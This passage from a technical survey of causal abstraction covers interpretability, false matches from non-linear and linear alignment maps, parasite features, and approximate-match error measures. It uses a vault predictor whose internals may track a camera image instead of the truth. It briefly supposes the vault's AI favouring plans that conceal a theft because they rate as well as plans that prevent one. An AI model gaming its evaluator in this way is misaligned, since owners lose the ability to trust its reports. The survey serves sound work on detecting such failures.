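Suppose the owner takes *a* to be the diamond variable. Copying *a* from a concealed theft into an undisturbed run gives the code (3, 0). Her model predicts an empty pedestal, so she makes the map send (3, 0) to *u* = 1 and a value of *v* that no run produces, such as 30. The predictor then forecasts an empty pedestal. She does the same for the other eleven mixtures, choosing *u* to match her model's prediction and a new value of *v* each time to keep the map invertible. All 16 swaps pass. Reading *a* = 0 or 2 as "present" and *a* = 1 or 3 as "gone" gives the right answer about the diamond in every run.

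A rival model replaces the diamond with the person's belief. Its inner variable is 1 if there is no theft or if someone has tampered with the camera. The camera shows a diamond if the variable is 1 or if someone has tampered. This model gives the right camera image in all four runs. To match it, the owner only has to change the map so that two mixtures, (3, 0) and (3, 1), have *u* = 0. Again all 16 swaps pass. The number *a* is the same as before, but 3 now means that the diamond is present.

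The two maps are identical on every ordinary run, so the predictor's behaviour on its own gives no reason to prefer either. The owner's labelled pairs don't help, because both of the disputed mixtures need a concealed theft as the source. An unrestricted map trained on the nine pairs she can label could reach 100% with either reading of the concealed theft.

The theorem extends this to any predictor that meets the assumptions, and to any inner variable, as long as the algorithm containing the variable forecasts the camera correctly when nobody intervenes. The variable need not affect the forecast. Zaghw and colleagues observe that an exact match shows that two models agree under corresponding interventions, but not where in the network each high-level variable is. In the example, *a* has its own location only in the new code. Overwriting *a* changes both *u* and *v* in the predictor, and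 the new value of *u* comes from the owner's hypothesis.

### Matches on networks that cannot do the task

An experimenter cannot write out such a table for a real network, so she would have to learn the map from examples. Sutter and colleagues tried this with three kinds of map. The first left the units unchanged and only searched for the best way to group them. The second was linear, as in distributed alignment search. The third was a reversible network, a neural network whose output always determines its input. Adding layers to it makes the map more complex.

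The first experiment used the sameness task and a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. For the model that judges each pair separately, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in the original study. A reversible network with ten layers, used as the map, scored close to 100% in all three. The judgments had seemed to be available only in the early layers because the maps were linear. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

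They also tested Pythia, a family of language models available in several sizes and at many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first, and it answers with the other name. Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found perfect matches at all four sizes before training, when the weights were still random. They could also match the algorithm, less accurately, to the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

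The largest of these models began to do the task at about step 3,000 of its training. With an eight-layer reversible network as the alignment map, the model matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Sutter and colleagues repeated the comparison on five separately trained copies of this model, one of which never learned the task. In another, they found no match even with a complex map, which they attributed to poor training of the map.

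These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A likely reason is that the score counts only runs with a swap. In those runs the activations pass through the map, which can translate them into ones that lead to the right answer, even if the network would never produce those from the input.

### Existence without learning

One hypothesis for the sameness task, the algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object, scored about 50% with all three kinds of map. By the theorem, a perfect map should exist, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the obstacle. The reversible network scored over 99% on its training swaps when there were only 1,000 of them, but never above 55% when there were 1.28 million. It had enough capacity to fit the small set but not the large one.

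The network's activations still contained the information. Among 1.28 million inputs, no two gave identical activations, and the same was true in each of ten repetitions. But inputs that agree on both judgments have activations that are very close together. In the third layer, the nearest two were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the nearest two inputs that differ in a judgment. A map that recovers the first object has to magnify these differences correctly for every input.

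A map that fits its training cases may fail on others. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but used names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated it with one set of names for training and another for testing. Even complex maps then failed on the untrained model, but on the fully trained model the reversible network still scored 100% and a linear map did reasonably well. The match on the untrained model therefore seems to have depended on the particular names the map had seen.

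Sutter and colleagues accept this limit. The map in their proof uses complete knowledge of the network and of every input, which they describe as extreme overfitting, and they do not claim that anyone could learn it from limited data. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that such maps are hard to learn and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. Their remark about reversible networks is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but not of the Pythia results.

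### Asking for prediction as well as control

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. They hold that a network does implement every algorithm that some map matches to it, because the map lets an experimenter control the network in every way the algorithm describes. She can change one variable while leaving the others alone, and the network responds as predicted. They suggest reading the proof as a method for gaining this control. They also compare the theorem to results that people usually welcome, such as Conant and Ashby's (1970) claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In those results too, inner structure is inferred from good performance, with no limit on how the structure is encoded.

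Some philosophers would instead tighten the definition of implementation, either by allowing only natural groupings of states or by requiring that we first establish by other means what each state represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the theory of causal explanation cannot supply such rules, since an unnatural map gives just as much control as a natural one. The second rule would also be of little use to the owner of the vault, because she is trying to find out which state represents the diamond.

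Geiger, Harding and Icard give up the idea that every true claim of implementation explains something. They think a true claim would be nearly all we could ask for if we cared only about one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one moment. In practice, researchers observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere. They also want to predict how further training will change it, and they seldom have an exact definition of the task.

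Their example is a child who solves the sameness task with shapes and faces. If she judges each pair and then compares the two judgments, she should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, she was not making a general judgment of sameness about the faces. An algorithm explains her success to the extent that it supports such predictions, which requires the new objects to affect the same inner states as the old ones. A map that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect that they will.

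For neural networks they cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025), which used only linear maps. The variables it located helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail. In the price task described earlier, for instance, the amounts might be in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Roughly, the model gave the right answer when it had matched the new input to an algorithm it already used.

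This standard handles the worst cases well. The map for the untrained Pythia model fails it when the names change, and the stone supports no predictions. The standard would also protect the owner from a map that merely stores answers, because she could train a map on some kinds of tampering and score it on another kind that she understands but left out of the training.

It does less to separate the diamond from the belief. Predicting the forecasts alone cannot separate them, because the owner's model and its rival give the same camera image in every run without an intervention. In runs with an intervention, the two models disagree only when the source contains a theft the owner doesn't know about. Scoring the map on a kind of tampering she left out doesn't help either, because the belief of an observer who knows every kind of tampering she knows would also pass that test.

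### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps. A linear map has too few parameters to store a long table of answers. For example, a rotation of a layer with 16 units has only 120 adjustable angles, and the same angles must work for all 1.28 million training swaps. Later layers can easily read linear information, so a linear map also tends to find variables that the network could plausibly use.

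The best evidence for the restriction comes from networks whose algorithm Sutter and colleagues chose themselves. Each input is three pairs of objects. The answer is yes if the first and middle pairs both match, or if the middle and last pairs both match. One algorithm checks these two conditions separately and then whether either holds. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the other two does. Both algorithms always give the same answer, but their inner variables differ.

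Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the two conditions by making swaps during training and correcting the network until it responded as that algorithm predicts. A linear map in its second layer then scored 100% for that algorithm and about 75% for the alternative. In a second network, trained to use the alternative, a linear map scored 100% for the alternative and about 65% for the two-condition algorithm. With reversible networks as maps, the difference almost disappeared in the first network and vanished in the second, so an experimenter could no longer tell which algorithm each network used.

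The experiment favours linear maps partly by design, though. Training placed the variables in particular units of the second layer, where a linear map can always find them, so the result does not show that networks trained in the ordinary way store their variables like this. The Pythia results are more direct evidence on that question. There the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find that this pattern draws them to the linear view, but they say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. They add that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may do some of the task itself.

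The growing list of encodings that look non-linear is weaker evidence against restricting alignment maps to linear ones than it seems. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can separate from everything else in the layer. The rule that turns the contents of the plane into a high-level value may be any function, so it can depend on the angle. Olah and Jermyn (2024) make the related argument that a linear representation can have several dimensions.

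The small recurrent networks that repeat sequences are a harder case. They store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size, so the same symbol might be a hundred times larger in one position than in another. When a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line in activation space. No rotation can put the two positions into separate subspaces, although the network uses them separately. If a predictor stored the diamond this way, a search limited to linear maps would miss it, and the owner might wrongly conclude that the predictor does not track the diamond.

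Restricting the alignment map also makes the evidence circular. Researchers want to use causal abstraction to learn how networks encode information, but each version of the method assumes an answer in advance. Early searches over single units assumed that each variable has its own units, and distributed alignment search assumes linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing the results from several kinds of map, but they have no rule for interpreting the differences.

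Work from 2026 has mostly refined the restriction. Sun and Toneva build it into their definition of a representation. They require linear maps between the activations and the variables in both directions, and limit the size of these maps so that neither can magnify a difference between two states. This limit would exclude any map that relied on magnifying distances as small as those between the inputs in the sameness network. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that several maps can still match the same pair of models.

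### Weighing accuracy against complexity

A less rigid reply is to allow any map but give more weight to a match when the map is simple. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer some support for this. They argue that people look for compact, general algorithms, and that a system that learns to solve a hard task efficiently may well arrive at something similar. They cite evidence that networks begin to generalise at about the time orderly algorithms replace memorised answers in their hidden layers.

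In the Pythia experiment, only the more complex maps matched the algorithm before training. As training went on, maps with one or two layers came to match it perfectly, and by the end a linear map almost did. The eight-layer map alone would show no difference between the random network and the trained one, but the complexity a map needed to match the algorithm decreased as the model learned to use it.

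The difficulty is to say how much complexity is too much. Researchers faced the same question with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a quantity that the network never computes. They proposed several remedies:

- measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and discounting its score accordingly;
- reporting accuracy for a whole range of complexities;
- counting the information needed to describe the probe together with its errors;
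- training probes without labels.

Sutter and colleagues say that none of these settled the matter and that causal abstraction now has the same problem, which they call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, while unrestricted maps find variables whether or not the network uses them, and there is no principled way to choose a point in between. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think that a variable is encoded linearly, and otherwise examining the trade-off.

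*Parasite Features* similarly recommends trying more expressive maps on difficult tasks when simple ones fail, but warns that expressive maps make spurious matches more likely. Its experiments also find spurious matches with some linear maps, so using a simple map reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Penalizing complex alignment maps would rule out many of the vault owner's strangest candidates. It would help her choose between the diamond and the belief only if one needed a more complex map than the other. In the predictor with units *u* and *v*, the two maps differ in two entries of a table, so they are almost equally complex. The penalty would not break the tie between *h*₁ and *h*₃ in the previous section either, since both are single units that need no re-coding.

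## False matches under restricted alignment maps

Researchers usually respond to the theorem that every network implements every algorithm by allowing only linear alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues wrote that the problem in their theorem does not arise under this restriction. But even a linear map can match a network to a variable that the network does not use. *Parasite Features*, which shares several authors with their paper, gives examples in trained language models. The main idea came from an earlier dispute over swaps along a single direction.

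### A direction with two halves

In the simplest linear search, the experimenter looks for one direction in a layer's activation space. The experimenter measures the positions of the source and base states along that direction, then moves the base state along it until the positions match. This swap can change the output as predicted only if the original positions differ and movement along the direction affects the output.

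Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can track a concept through one component and affect the output through another, unrelated one. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input, *x*. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit copies the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries the input to the output.

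Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the first unit alone doesn't change the output because the output doesn't depend on it, and swapping the second alone doesn't either because it is 0 in both runs. But a swap along the direction made of equal parts of the first and second units moves the base state to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as swapping the third unit would give. This happens because the swap along the combined direction turns the difference in the first unit into a change in the second, which affects the output.

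Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. It can do the task described earlier for Pythia, in which a sentence names two people, repeats one name and should end with the other. A previous study had found that some components in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that others in layers 9 to 11 use this record to pick the right name. One block in layer 8, which expands its input to 3,072 hidden units and compresses the result to 768 numbers, had seemed to contribute almost nothing.

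The experiment used distributed alignment search to look for the name's position in the hidden units of this block and in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100% there is no preference left on average, and above that the model favours the wrong name.

| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers changed |
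|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden units of the block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name-picking components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The block compresses its 3,072 dimensions to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of those dimensions don't affect its output. Without them, the learned direction lost most of its effect. Replacing the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine record of the name's position. They consider the residual stream a safer place to search because every update at a given word passes through it,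 so a signal from an earlier component cannot bypass the swap.

### Whether the result is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the block's direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), largely the same group that developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such directions reveal how networks spread information over many units.

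Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the check in the second row of the table can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit clearly carries the signal. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so under the check, the third unit would count as an illusion.

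This result depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length moves the base state to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the good direction look worse, but in this network it restores the full effect. But the rescaled check is no better, because it also gives 5 for the illusory direction. This network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and the remainder of any other direction points the same way.

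Their more general point is that earlier layers determine how activations vary, and nothing keeps that variation out of the dimensions that the next step ignores. A direction that genuinely carries a variable can therefore have a large ignored part. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the small network is ambiguous, because rotating its hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of the third unit. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix units from different components, which they find implausible.

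Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since the model itself gets about 92% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components contribute to the choice of name, so a component matters if changing it removes almost half the preference, even if doing so alone rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger against a second experiment, which changed facts in a larger GPT-2 model, such as making it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues learned and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and success on that pair may only show that the model can output the source's answer. Wu and colleagues ask for many training examples and separate test examples. The sentence experiment met this standard by using new names and sentence patterns.

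Swapping the whole block gives the best evidence against the block's direction. The swap requires no choice about how to split a direction, and it shows that the block's ordinary activity does not push the model towards the other name.

### Joining directions that the network keeps apart

Joining an ignored half to a dormant half is an extreme case of a false match. *Parasite Features* shows that a false match can also join two directions that the network uses for different purposes. The paper introduces this with a language model that has one extra neuron, which is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour. But swapping values along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number makes gender control the verb. Replacing the value for "the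 woman" with the value for "the man" pushes the model towards "are", although the subject's gender has no effect on the verb in English. The paper calls the joined variable a parasite feature.

Its main theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can join two directions in this way:

- a separating direction exists, along which every input with the feature lies beyond some distance on one side of zero and every input without it lies beyond the same distance on the other;
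- a steering direction exists, along which a large enough push one way gives one output and a large enough push the other way gives the other;
- the two directions are not parallel, and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart, compared with the scatter within each group, for one multiplier to work for every pair.

The map measures how far the source and base differ along the separating direction, multiplies the difference by a fixed factor, and moves the base state that far along the steering direction. Suppose that, along the separating direction, one group lies between 1 and 1.2 and the other between −1.2 and −1. Along the steering direction, all states lie between −1 and 1, and the output changes only when the state passes 2 or −2. Two inputs from different groups differ by at least 2, and the state may need to move by more than 3 to change the output, so the factor must exceed 1.5.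 Two inputs from the same group differ by at most 0.2, and the state must move by less than 1 to be sure of leaving the output unchanged, so the factor must be below 5. A factor of 3 meets both conditions.

A rotation cannot enlarge differences, so it can find parasite features only under stricter conditions. A second theorem shows that it can do so when the groups are far enough apart and the scatter is small. In this example, the groups would have to lie more than 3 away from zero instead of 1. Both proofs also assume that the network gives the algorithm's answer when nothing is swapped, although the listed conditions omit this. A predictor that forecasts the camera correctly would meet this requirement for the owner's model of the vault.

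### Gender and verbs, carries and sums

To test the idea, the researchers invented a rule that no competent model of English should follow. Under this rule, the verb is singular after a singular masculine subject, as in "The man next to the counter is", and plural after a singular feminine subject. They searched for a variable obeying the rule in pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, using 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 new pairs for testing.

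Their map first rotates the layer and then applies an invertible linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates. Each swap replaces one of the two resulting coordinates. The map is only slightly more flexible than the rotation in distributed alignment search, but on the new pairs it let the subject's gender control the verb's number, with a strong effect in many layers. A plain rotation had some effect but was less consistent.

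The pattern was similar in Qwen2-1.5b, a model from a different family. In GPT2-Medium, the rotation alone did as well as the more flexible map. Each shifted the odds between singular and plural about twelvefold at its best layer. The researchers suggest that rotations may already find parasite features in GPT2-Medium, but they did not investigate further.

A false match is more likely to mislead researchers when it involves a variable they expect to find, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition, than when it involves an absurd rule. Rotations had largely failed to find the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the search succeeded with the more flexible map. Swapping the carry changed the answer by 10, as the human model of addition predicts.

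Two further tests suggest that Llama does not use this variable to add. In the first, the researchers erased the two-dimensional plane found with the map at layer 20 and let the model finish its computation. Its accuracy on the sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing random planes of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest, but it would be much larger if most carries depended on the plane.

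The other test kept the carry as the separating feature but required the swap to change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. A carry cannot change a sum by 3, for example, so no sensible model of addition includes such a variable. The search still reached at least 96.6% for every number. Since the search can make the carry change the answer by any of these amounts, it gives little support to the claim that the model uses the carry to change the answer by 10.

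The researchers also trained the map to make a sentence's topic control its sentiment label, linking entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative" regardless of the adjectives. On test sentences with new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. This match was less exact because swaps between sentences on the same topic, which should have had no effect, also shifted the odds.

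### Looking at the geometry

Networks may store some variables in forms that a rotation cannot isolate, so the success of the more flexible map does not by itself show that a match is false. *Parasite Features* therefore examines the plane that the map finds. The researchers choose points across the plane, move the state of a randomly chosen test input to each point, and record how the output changes.

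For both the gender variable and the carry, the model's ordinary states form two separate clusters, but both lie in a region where the output stays the same. Interventions change the output by moving the state perpendicular to the line between the clusters.

As a control, the researchers searched pythia-1b for a variable it should have, the grammatical number of the subject, which determines "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". Each cluster lies inside the region that produces its own output, and one direction can both separate the inputs and steer the verb. Swaps shifted the odds by a factor of about 74, so the geometry differed between the two cases even though interventions had strong effects in both.

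The paper notes that networks can compensate for a missing component, so an unchanged score after erasure is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the plane. Erasure cannot test the gender rule because the model never followed it. The definition of a parasite feature also depends on the two directions being causally independent. The paper doesn't define causal independence formally, but it gives two conditions, either of which it considers sufficient in general: the directions concern unrelated features of the data, or moving along one doesn't change the output boundary set by the other. Llama might still have a carry variable in some non-linear form. How often false matches occur in ordinary research remains open.

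### States reached only under intervention

Combining parts of two runs in a swap can create a state that no single run produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the ordinary states of two units fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that, for most shapes, enough swaps of single coordinates will produce a state outside the ordinary range. In experiments with three common methods, including a form of distributed alignment search, the altered states differed measurably from natural ones.

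An intervention that pushes activations outside the range ordinary inputs produce is sometimes harmless. A change in dimensions that all later computation ignores doesn't affect the output. Other changes activate a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use, which can produce exactly the output the experimenter hoped for. They can also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmful depends on the claim. The pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it matters to someone who wants to know how the network normally works.

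They reduce the problem by penalizing the search when it moves the state away from natural ones. In the earlier experiment on Alpaca's price task, the penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy, and on small artificial tasks a version of it improved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. They present this as a first step. The penalty would catch a dormant direction more reliably than a parasite feature, because a parasite feature can use a steering direction that is active on other inputs. The altered state may then be one that the network reaches naturally from a different sentence.

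Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose another check, comparing each learned direction with a swap of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state swap involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state moves the output by 4 and a learned part moves it by 6, the rest must move it back by 2. A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will favour parts whose effect exceeds that of the whole state.

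In one test on movie reviews, swapping a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Inside the networks studied, swapping learned directions had larger effects than swapping whole states at most places, including some where the whole-state swap had no significant effect. Training the search to reproduce the network's own effect, instead of making the source's answer as likely as possible, removed most of the excess. Interchange intervention accuracy often fails to reveal this problem because it records only whether the answer changed.

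A direction is not necessarily a false match just because patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. A direction is more worrying when patching it has an effect but patching the whole state has none, as in the layer 8 block.

### A false diamond variable

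None of these studies tested anything like the vault, but the same construction works there. In the original predictor, *h*₁ tracks the diamond, *h*₂ records tampering, and the forecast shows a diamond if either is 1. Suppose we add a unit *g* to the same layer that equals the person's belief, but no other part of the model uses it. Then *g* is 0 after an open theft and 1 in the other three kinds of run.

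Now suppose the owner re-codes the layer with a linear, invertible map that keeps *g* and replaces *h*₁ with *h*₁ − *g*. If the owner swaps *g* and keeps *h*₁ − *g* from the base, converting back to the original units also changes *h*₁, by the difference between the two values of *g*. Swapping the idle belief unit therefore changes the forecast through the real diamond unit.

In the nine pairs that the owner can label, *g* always equals *h*₁, so the swap passes every time. It fails on two of the full 16 pairs, neither of which she can label. Both copy a concealed theft into a run without tampering, where *g* indicates a diamond but the human model predicts an empty pedestal. Earlier, swapping the belief unit *h*₃ directly failed on one of her nine pairs, so the linear map lets a belief reading pass a test that had ruled one out without the map.

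The belief unit passes because it agrees with the diamond on the labelled runs, and any other unit that agreed there would also pass. A probe trained on those runs would show the same agreement. If a linear map can join any separating direction to a suitable steering direction, a perfect interchange score adds little to the probe's result. The steering direction must still respond correctly to tampering, so varied pairs rule out some false matches. For example, joining *g* to *h*₃ instead would fail on the labelled pair with tampering in the base and an open theft in the source.

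One check in this literature is to erase *g*. This leaves every forecast unchanged, which shows that the predictor does not use *g*. The owner must erase only the direction that the map reads, because the whole plane also contains *h*₁, which the predictor needs. But erasure would also flag an idle unit as unused even if it tracked the diamond perfectly, and it could wrongly flag a variable that the predictor stores twice. It wouldn't flag a belief variable that the predictor uses, such as *h*₃.

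The geometric check would miss this false match because *h*₁ changes along with *g* on the labelled runs, so the ordinary states already lie in the regions that produce their own forecasts. The two coordinates differ only after a concealed theft, when *g* is 1 and *h*₁ is 0.

A researcher could test the search itself with a control hypothesis. She could search for the same kind of map, but one under which an irrelevant fact, such as the time of day, controls whether the forecast shows a diamond. If that search also scored close to 100%, she should give little weight to the diamond's score, and she would need a simpler map or a wider range of tests.

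New inputs help rule out a false match only if the candidates disagree on them. The false link between topic and sentiment carried over to unfamiliar words because the model could still tell food from entertainment. For the same reason, more videos of ordinary days and clumsy thefts would not expose *g*. A staged theft with a hidden camera trick would expose it if the owner knows the trick and *g* follows a viewer who doesn't.

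## Approximate abstraction: what a nearly perfect score leaves open

Exact abstraction allows no failures, but most matches that researchers find in language models have some. The best variable in Alpaca passed 90% of its swaps, and the best candidate for a carried 1 in Llama 3.1 passed 65%. Researchers can measure the error in these matches in several ways. The choice of measure matters for the vault because a part of the predictor that tracks what the camera shows can score 99% as the diamond variable and still be wrong about every concealed theft.

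### Measuring the error

Approximate matches are normal outside neural networks too. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern use the example of El Niño, a recurring warming of the equatorial Pacific. The low-level model has wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid. The high-level model has one variable for the wind and one for the temperature, and each value of the wind variable covers many different wind maps. The match is exact only if all the maps under one value lead to the same temperature value in the same conditions. Researchers learned a model like this from data, and one of its temperature values corresponded to El Niño, but the model's predictions were only roughly right.

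Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern start from a distance between two states of the high-level model. For each low-level intervention *i* and each input *u*, they compare the two routes in the equation for exact transformation. The error is the largest distance between the results:

error = max over *i* and *u* of distance( τ(*L* with *u* and *i*), *H* with *u*′ and ω(*i*) ),

where *u*′ is the high-level input paired with *u*. If there are several ways to pair the inputs, they use the one that gives the smallest error. The high-level model is an approximate abstraction to within α if the error is at most α, and α = 0 gives the exact definition again.

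The researcher chooses the distance. One who doesn't care whether a model gets people's height right can give height no weight, while another may give it nearly all the weight. In the vault example, a distance that compares only camera images doesn't count a mistake about the diamond if the image is still correct.

When the inputs have probabilities, Beckers and his co-authors average the distance over inputs instead of taking the worst input, but they still take the worst intervention. For people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones, they also define a measure based on the probability that the distance reaches a given threshold.

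Another version also averages over the ways of carrying out an intervention. In principle, someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan almost never does this, so the case should count for very little. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern remark that excluding rare cases is often the whole point of an abstraction. But a rare case is the vault owner's reason for looking inside the predictor.

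Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues combine these choices in one definition. The researcher picks a way to compare two states, a probability distribution over interventions, a statistic that summarises the comparisons, and a cutoff for an acceptable match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the version in which each comparison scores 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average.

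One of their examples shows how an average can mislead. A short model adds two numbers after rounding each down to a multiple of ten, so it adds 17 and 25 as 10 + 20 = 30. The true total, 42, rounds down to 40. The short model is wrong by 10 whenever the ones digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and it is right otherwise. Its average error is therefore 4.5, although it is never wrong by 4.5. (The formula in the paper takes remainders instead of rounding down, but the average is the same.)

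Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the user. They suggest that, for safety reasons, some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful interpretation while errors on others matter less.

### The vault with rare tampering

Suppose theft happens in half of all runs, and tampering happens independently with probability *e*. The owner tests *h*₃, the unit in the original predictor that holds the camera image, as if it were the diamond variable. As in the table of 16 swaps, the swap fails when the source has a theft and its tampering differs from the base's, so the probability of failure is

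½ × 2*e*(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*).

At *e* = 0.01 the failure rate is 0.0099, so *h*₃ scores about 99%. Half of the failures come from copying a concealed theft into a run without tampering, and the other half from copying an open theft into a run with tampering.

If the owner reads *h*₃ to learn whether the diamond is there, she gets the right answer in 99.5% of runs, but in those runs she could have got it by looking at the screen. The other 0.5% are the concealed thefts, and *h*₃ is wrong in all of them.

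We can compare *h*₃ with a real diamond variable in a less tidy predictor. Swapping this variable gives the wrong forecast 2% of the time, whatever the source, for reasons unrelated to tampering. The table shows each candidate's error under three measures, with the source as the choice of intervention and the base as the input.

| How the errors are combined | Diamond variable with 2% random failures | Camera unit *h*₃ |
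|---|---|---|
| Average over sources and bases | 2% | 1% |
| Average over bases, for the worst source | 2% | 99% |
| Worst source and worst base | 100% | 100% |

The camera unit, *h*₃, looks like a better diamond variable than the real one on the plain average, which is what interchange intervention accuracy reports. The worst case over everything cannot separate the two, because almost any real network fails on some pair. The middle row does separate them, but the worst source for *h*₃ is a concealed theft, which the owner cannot label. If she leaves concealed thefts out, the worst remaining source is an open theft, the error of *h*₃ on the same measure drops to 0.5%, and *h*₃ again looks better than the real diamond variable.

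Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern prove a theorem that helps interpret a score like 99%. If a high-level model is an approximate constructive abstraction of some system, there is always another system, with the same variables but different mechanisms, that the high-level model describes exactly. For the human model with *h*₃ as the diamond, one such system is a predictor in which *h*₃ copies *h*₁ and the forecast is 1 if *h*₃ or *h*₂ is 1. This predictor makes the same forecasts as the original in every ordinary run. But after a concealed theft, its *h*₃ is 0 whereas the original's is 1, so the human model exactly describes a predictor that differs from the owner's on the question she wants answered.

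### Choosing the test inputs

Random sampling makes the failures of *h*₃ hard to find. Among pairs in which neither run is a concealed theft, *h*₃ fails about once in 400. The owner would need about 1,200 such pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and she might well mistake it for noise.

She can do much better by choosing the pairs. If every base has tampering but no theft, and every source is an open theft, *h*₃ fails every time, while the noisy diamond variable still passes 98% of the time, so twenty pairs would be plenty to tell them apart. Using all four kinds of run equally often also helps, but less, because the score returns to the earlier 12 out of 16.

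To choose the pairs, the owner has to suspect that tampering separates the candidates, and she needs a few runs in which she knows that someone tampered with the camera while the diamond was in place. If tampering takes a form she wouldn't recognise, a larger sample doesn't help, because she will mislabel those runs.

A score on chosen pairs doesn't estimate how often a candidate fails in ordinary use, and a score on random pairs gives little information about rare cases, so she needs both. The rate of tampering may not stay at 1% either. If the SmartVault's AI rated its plans by *h*₃, a plan that conceals a theft would rate as highly as a plan that prevents one, and tampering could be much more common among the plans it picks than among the test runs.

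Choosing pairs doesn't help with the modified predictor from earlier, where *h*₃ passes every pair the owner can label. At *e* = 0.01, it scores 99.5% overall.

### Matches that hold across a range of conditions

A researcher can require a match to hold across many mixes of inputs instead of choosing test cases by hand. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) call the probability distribution over outside factors an environment. An exact transformation has to hold in one environment. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition requires a match in all environments, which nobody can check from data. Felekis and colleagues propose an intermediate requirement, that the match hold in every environment from a chosen set.

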